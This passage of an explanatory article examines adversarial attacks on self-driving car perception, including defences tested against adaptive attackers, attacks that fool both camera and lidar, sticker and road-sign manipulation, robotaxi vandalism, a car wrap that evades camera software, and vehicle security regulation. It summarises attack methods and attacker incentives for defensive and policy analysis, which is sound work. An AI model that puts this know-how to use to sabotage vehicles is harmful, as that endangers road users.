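Other defences failed for similar reasons. Talluri recounts that researchers broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018. When Croce and Hein later re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten points. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found that the apparent robustness of diffusion-model cleaning also collapses once the attacker correctly calculates the gradient through the cleaning step and allows for its randomness.

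In the driving tests, Chen and colleagues took their test images from the same pool of attacked images they used for training, so none of the attacks were designed against the retrained networks. They also tested the filters and the diffusion model on images that an attacker unaware of these defences might have made. The results therefore show how the defences perform against an attacker who does not adapt to them, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

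Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that adapting would be difficult because it would require very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for two of their attacks, but the ghost objects are a digital perturbation. An attacker who can edit the image could look for a δ that maximises

driving error − λ × probability that the detector raises an alarm

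where λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. *AD²* does not test such an attack.

Even a good standard test can miss weaknesses. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard had robust accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, measured on the same 1,000 images. RobustBench also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks on its models, in case new defences are specialised to resist AutoAttack. No fixed benchmark can include every adaptive attack, because each has to be designed for a particular defence and takes a long time to design.

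### Memory and maps

Some defences do not require the network to resist the attack. One is a car's memory for signs, which makes hiding attacks harder but appearing attacks easier.

A detailed map could help against both missed and fake signs. If it records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when its camera misses the sign, and it can treat an unmapped sign as suspicious. But the car still has to obey some unmapped signs, such as those at roadworks or held by construction workers, and an attacker could imitate these. A map also cannot show pedestrians or broken-down cars, so it cannot help when the camera misses one.

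### Several sensors

A camera attack may not affect lidar or radar, so a second sensor could expose the error. How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera attack works 80 per cent of the time, while the lidar independently misses 5 per cent of real obstacles and reports a false one 1 per cent of the time.

| Rule for accepting an object | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
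|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 80% |
| Either sensor is enough | 4% | 80.2% |
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 0.8% |

Each rule nearly eliminates one kind of attack but does nothing to stop the other. For traffic signs, the choice is limited because radar cannot read a speed limit and ordinary lidar can do little more than detect the sign.

Modern systems often use a learned network instead of a fixed rule to combine sensor data. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges the sensors' data before looking for objects, from late fusion, which compares the objects each sensor has found. They observe that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it.

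Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that combining lidar with a camera protected systems against existing attacks that inserted false points into lidar data. They then designed an attack that places the false points in line with a real object in the camera's view, so that the two sensors seem to agree. All eight perception systems they tested, with and without fusion, were significantly vulnerable to it.

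An attacker can also deceive both sensors with a single object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of objects such as a traffic cone. An object's shape affects both the lidar's points and the camera's pixels, so they could optimise it against both sensors at once. With full knowledge of the perception software, they hid the objects more than 90 per cent of the time. In simulation, a car running Baidu's Apollo system hit the object in every run. They also 3D-printed an object and confirmed the effect with real sensors, but the collisions happened only in simulation.

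Disturbing the camera images alone can make a driving model fail even if it also uses lidar. Sahu and colleagues attacked the camera images of two models that use both sensors, TransFuser and InterFuser, and left the lidar data unchanged. They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every camera frame cut TransFuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5.

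InterFuser performed better under most of the other attacks, which the researchers attribute to a separate safety controller that limits its actions. Its score rose to 100 in some runs under attack because it had driven so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time. All the drives used a single route, so small differences between scores mean little.

Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on two sensors at once. They pasted a picture of a real pedestrian into a recorded camera image and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The perception model detected the inserted pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

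This is weak evidence about fusion. The researchers used no attack hardware and assumed that an attacker could produce these signals. They call their model, PointPillars, a fusion model, but earlier in the paper they list it among lidar-only algorithms. If the model did not use camera data, the false points alone would explain the detection.

### Measuring what the training data lack

People who think gaps in the training data are the main problem would rather fill them than defend a network trained on incomplete data. They first have to find the gaps, and counting images is a poor guide because a million similar motorway scenes add little variety.

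Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring how unfamiliar an image is to a particular network. Each image produces a pattern of activity in the network's neurons. For a classifier, one version of the measure is

surprise = a / b

The surprise of a new image is a divided by b, where a is the distance from the image's pattern to the nearest training pattern of the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training pattern to the nearest one of any other class. If a is 3 and b is 6, the surprise is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the new image is farther from its predicted class than that class is from its neighbour. Networks that output a steering angle have no classes, so for these Kim and colleagues estimate how common similar patterns were in training and treat rare patterns as surprising.

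To measure how well a set of test images covers the possibilities, they divide the range of surprise into equal intervals and calculate the share of intervals that contain at least one image. For one steering network, 5,614 ordinary test images covered 30 per cent of the range. Adding 700 images with a black rectangle raised coverage to 42 per cent, and another 700 with several rectangles did not change it. A further 700 with altered lighting raised it to 76 per cent.

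Classifiers made more errors on surprising images. Adversarial examples were usually more surprising than ordinary images, but in one layer of a digit classifier, examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack were less surprising than clean digits. A developer who looked only for surprising images in that layer would have missed these errors.

Kim and colleagues also retrained networks on sets of 100 altered images, which were either adversarial examples or synthetic pictures with changed lighting and black rectangles. Choosing images from the full range of surprise gave the best results in 13 of 23 comparisons, and a wider range improved accuracy by up to 77.5 per cent. The experiment supports choosing varied images, but doesn't show that photographs of rare objects protect a network against perturbations.

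### Finding failures before fixing them

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye use a scaling rule to argue that adding data alone is too slow. In many learning systems, the average loss falls roughly as a power of the number of training samples n:

loss ∝ n^(−α)

They put α at 0.1 or less. At 0.1, reducing the loss from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. This figure is very sensitive to α. It would be about 10¹³ with an exponent of 0.3, which is still out of reach for driving data, and 10,000 with the classical value of 1. Loss is also not the same as the accident rate.

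They trace the slow progress to the rarity that Liu and Feng describe and to the fact that a recording shows only one of many acceptable ways to drive. Their remedy is to separate finding failures from fixing them. They write the goal as

min over θ of max over s of E [ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

where s is a type of scene, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and G(s) supplies variations of it. Like adversarial training, this pits a learner against an adversary, but the adversary chooses scenes instead of pixel values. The average and the maximum also change places. Adversarial training averages over images after finding the worst perturbation of each, while Mobileye's version looks for the scene with the worst average. One mislabelled or freakish image therefore has little influence.

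Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools for doing this. Meteor examines a failure and proposes an explanation, for example that the network overlooks low obstacles that blend into the road. It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes to see whether the network fails on those too. If it does, Genario generates more examples with different weather, light and positions.

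The vendor is arguing for its own products, and neither article reports how much the tools reduced errors. The approach has some independent support. In the tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, a driving model reacted far more strongly to hazards after a short round of training on edited scenes. But Alcorn and colleagues found that a classifier trained on many views of particular 3D models still failed on new objects of the same kinds, so the training variations have to include different objects as well as different views.

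Researchers at the University of Michigan trained a vehicle on both crashes and near misses. This improved its safety performance by 90 per cent at a test facility, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, an account of research published in 2026. Near misses are useful because they show how a car can escape from a dangerous situation, and they are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing.

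The study concerns the algorithms that control a car's movement, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to camera perception. For a detector, the equivalent might be objects it found with barely enough confidence. Henry Liu, who led the research and co-wrote the paper on the curse of rarity, also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training against one failure is followed by another that nobody anticipated. An attacker would deliberately search for the new failure.

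### Whether rare objects and perturbations have the same remedy

Mobileye's method shows why defences and more data may not remove the weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call an error repeatable if it occurs in a scene that their tool can name, such as "pedestrian with legs hidden by a car". Someone can then search for more examples of that scene. A stop sign with a small perturbation looks like any other stop sign, so it has no distinctive description to search for, even though the error may recur in every frame.

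More photographs of rare objects could teach a network additional faint patterns if those patterns help predict the new labels. But the best results on CIFAR-10 benefited from extra synthetic images, used with adversarial training. Results on ImageNet provide little evidence either way, because 29 of the 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison used no additional data.

An experiment could settle the question for a given detector. Researchers would train four identical copies of it, each on the same number of extra images. One copy would get ordinary road scenes, another would get rare objects, and the other two would get adversarially altered versions of those sets. They would then test every copy on rare objects it had never seen, on new perturbations computed for that copy, and on printed patches.

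None of the studies of driving systems described here has compared copies of a network trained on ordinary scenes and on rare objects, with and without perturbations added to the training images. If the copy trained on unaltered rare objects resisted perturbations clearly better than the one trained on unaltered ordinary scenes, the weaknesses to perturbations and to rare objects would have a common cause that better data can reduce. If it improved only on rare objects, developers would need a separate defence against perturbations. Comparing the copies trained on altered images would show whether rare objects add any benefit when a network also trains on attacks.

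## Who would attack, and what the rules require

A developer deciding whether to pay for a separate defence against perturbations has to consider who would attack a car this way. An attacker has easier ways to interfere with a car, and some people already use those easier ways on robotaxis.

### Easier ways to defeat a stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what each can show a model. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture heavily because viewers won't mind. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face can show the phone anything. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction has nearly as much freedom as the thief, and can make any change to the sign or its surroundings, large or small.

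An attacker could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or push it over. None of this takes knowledge of machine learning. A fallen sign also goes undetected from every distance and angle and in any light, which designers of printed perturbations struggle to achieve. Gilmer and colleagues put the success rate against the network at 100 per cent, but a car that has the sign on its map can still stop.

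They therefore ask researchers who study small changes to name a setting in which the attacker needs the change to be small. Several such settings are possible for cars.

One reason to use a sticker rather than remove the sign is deniability. A road crew will replace a fallen sign, but a sticker that looks like vandalism may stay up for weeks. Suppose 50 driverless cars pass a junction each day. If half of them fail at a missing sign and the crew replaces it after a day, the attacker causes 25 failures. A sticker that fools only one car in ten but stays up for 30 days causes 150, unless the operator notices the pattern of failures first. This is a good reason to make a sticker that people ignore, but a much weaker one to make a perturbation they cannot see.

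An attacker may also want to harm driverless cars without harming human drivers, perhaps to discredit the technology. Removing a stop sign endangers everyone, whereas a pattern that only a network misreads doesn't affect human drivers, so they don't report it. This selectivity matters most for appearing attacks, because a stolen stop sign put up in the wrong place would stop everybody. But an attacker who is present can pick out the robotaxis by eye instead.

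Repeatability across a fleet is less persuasive than it sounds. If a pattern costs D to design and c to put up, using it at n junctions costs

c + D/n per junction

The design cost per junction shrinks as the number of junctions, n, grows, but the cost of putting up the pattern at each junction, c, stays the same. Reusing the pattern therefore makes it cheaper than cutting down signs only if putting up one copy costs less than cutting down one sign.

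Other attackers want to profit, and they may need the car to keep driving. For example, the route hijacking in *Beyond Crash* could divert a vehicle carrying cash, which cutting down road signs would not do. A thief who only needs to stop the vehicle can park in front of it.

### What people have done to robotaxis

In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. An organiser told NPR, in a story carried by KQED, that the group liked the image of an expensive car "being disabled by a common traffic cone". The group said it targeted only empty cars, and Waymo called the protest vandalism, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. Cruise, which also ran robotaxis in the city then, told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet.

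Other attacks were more violent. A crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo car in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger.

In Denver, a man has been pulling his Toyota Corolla in front of Waymo cars, boxing them in with cones and throwing eggs at them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the cars treat cones as marking places they must not enter. The Corolla belongs to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, so the man may resent the competition, but his motive is unconfirmed. Waymo put the cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office saw no damage and therefore no crime, though it was still collecting evidence. Police attribute about 30 incidents since September to him, according to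 *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf).

The Denver cones work because the cars' networks recognise them correctly. The man using them exploits a sensible rule about how a car should respond to cones. Better training data would not help, and a car that ignored cones would endanger road workers.

### What the absence of computed patterns shows

None of these people used a pattern computed to fool a neural network, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers prefer simple methods. But a subtle attack is unlikely to appear in news stories about cones and eggs, so we cannot conclude from them that nobody has tried one.

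A failed attack leaves a car driving normally past a dirty-looking sign. A successful one may look like an ordinary perception error unless investigators keep both the sign and the camera footage. If people recognise each attack with probability q, and N attacks take place independently, then

chance that none is recognised = (1 − q)ᴺ

If there are 20 attacks and each has a 50 per cent chance of being recognised, the chance that all 20 go unrecognised is about one in a million. If each has only a 5 per cent chance, it is 36 per cent. A record with no recognised attacks would therefore be good evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks but weak evidence against a few deniable ones.

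Until recently, attackers also had few targets. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and now add about 4 million a week. At that rate, the total will double in about 16 months.

### A car wrap against roadside cameras

People do use computed patterns outside laboratories, though for a different purpose. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computed pattern past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's roadside cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as model and colour. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising the car as a car, although the camera still records it. Swearingen says the pattern worked.

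Swearingen's system tests a pattern against detection software, adjusts it and tries again. He says he has run about 31 million tests and can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he has tried. The Flock test was therefore a small test of whether a pattern developed on models he could query would transfer to a commercial product. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell It Was A Car* points out that it was a single test and that the video had not yet come out. The project also sells the public a crowdfunded line of clothing with its patterns (Fast Company Middle East, 2026).

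This is better evidence that people want such patterns than that anyone would use them to attack a car. Swearingen's stated aim is privacy. His customers change the appearance of their own clothes or vehicles, and if a pattern fails, a camera identifies them, but nobody crashes. The wrap also doesn't need to be subtle, since the driver is hiding from software, not from other people.

Carscoops describes a second device, for which subtlety does matter. The journalist Benn Jordan demonstrated a clear number-plate sticker that leaves the plate legible to people but stops software from reading it correctly. Covering the plate would attract the police. This case comes close to the setting that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018, because the change must not look suspicious to a person standing behind the car.

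A privacy pattern could endanger its wearer even without a malicious attacker. If it stops a roadside camera's software from recognising a car or a person, it might do the same to the driver assistance system in the vehicle behind. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that an adversarial T-shirt could get a pedestrian hit. The accounts of Swearingen's project describe no test against a car's own cameras, so this risk is speculative.

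### Safety rules and security rules

Vehicle standards treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but cannot handle the situation, such as a network that overlooks a rare object. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, for which carmakers follow the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 and, in many countries, a binding UN regulation.

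That regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, add proportionate protections and test them. After that, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and report at least once a year.

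An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. It does not mention altered road signs or adversarial images, and its closest entries fit some camera attacks much better than others.

| Attack | Closest threat on the UN list | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Altering images on the car's internal network | Malicious internal messages, or hardware added to intercept data | Good |
| Supplying a network with a backdoor | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Fairly good, though the entry does not mention training data |
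| Shining light into the camera | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Partial, since the entry comes under threats to connectivity |
| Putting a patch on a road sign | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Doubtful, since the example is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor |
| Placing an unaltered rare object in the road | None | Depends on a general clause about other risks |

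The listed protections also favour electronics. For physical manipulation, the annex requires measures against unauthorised access, but someone can put a sticker on a sign without gaining access to the car. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which is more useful here, but lists this under the falsification of vehicle data such as mileage.

The general clause requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could use it to demand an assessment of adversarial patches. The authority must refuse approval to a manufacturer that skipped a listed threat, but if the threat is unlisted, someone first has to decide that the risk is relevant.

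Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies almost none of its high-risk requirements directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so Article 15's requirements will apply to carmakers only if the Commission includes them in those rules.

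### New rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they must also have an audited safety management system, record safety data and monitor the cars once they are on the road.

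The rules rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They rely less on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach suits rare road scenes, because no list of tests could cover them all. It also makes the assessment depend heavily on which scenes the manufacturer thinks of and how thoroughly the assessor questions the case.

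AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security products, says the new rules aim to prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries and keep to the existing approach to cybersecurity in Regulation 155. Guidance on reporting may also follow that approach. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, which might not include a misleading poster because it leaves every control unit intact.

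The UN adopted the requirements in two forms. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The global version takes effect only in countries that adopt it into their own law. The United States supported the work and said in January that it intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

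American regulators can already act on failures through recalls. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall can fix a weakness exposed by chance or by an attacker, but only after someone has found it.

### How a gap can pass both assessments

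Suppose a car's neural network overlooks a rare arrangement of roadside debris. The safety team estimates how often the car will encounter it by chance and judges the remaining risk acceptable. The security team looks for ways to hack the car's electronics and finds none. Both assessments could be complete by their own standards without covering the possibility that someone arranges the debris on purpose.

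Neither set of rules makes this outcome inevitable. An assessor could treat staged debris as another relevant risk under Regulation 155. Published attacks also make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

The comparison with a competent human driver could also help, depending on how assessors apply it. A car fooled by a pattern that wouldn't fool a person would fail a scene-by-scene comparison. If assessors compare overall safety records instead, the car could do better than people on average and still have the weakness.

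Manufacturers could close much of the gap without waiting for a new rule. The safety team already keeps a list of scenes that the car handles badly. The security team could pick out the ones a person could stage cheaply and assess those as if they were certain to occur.
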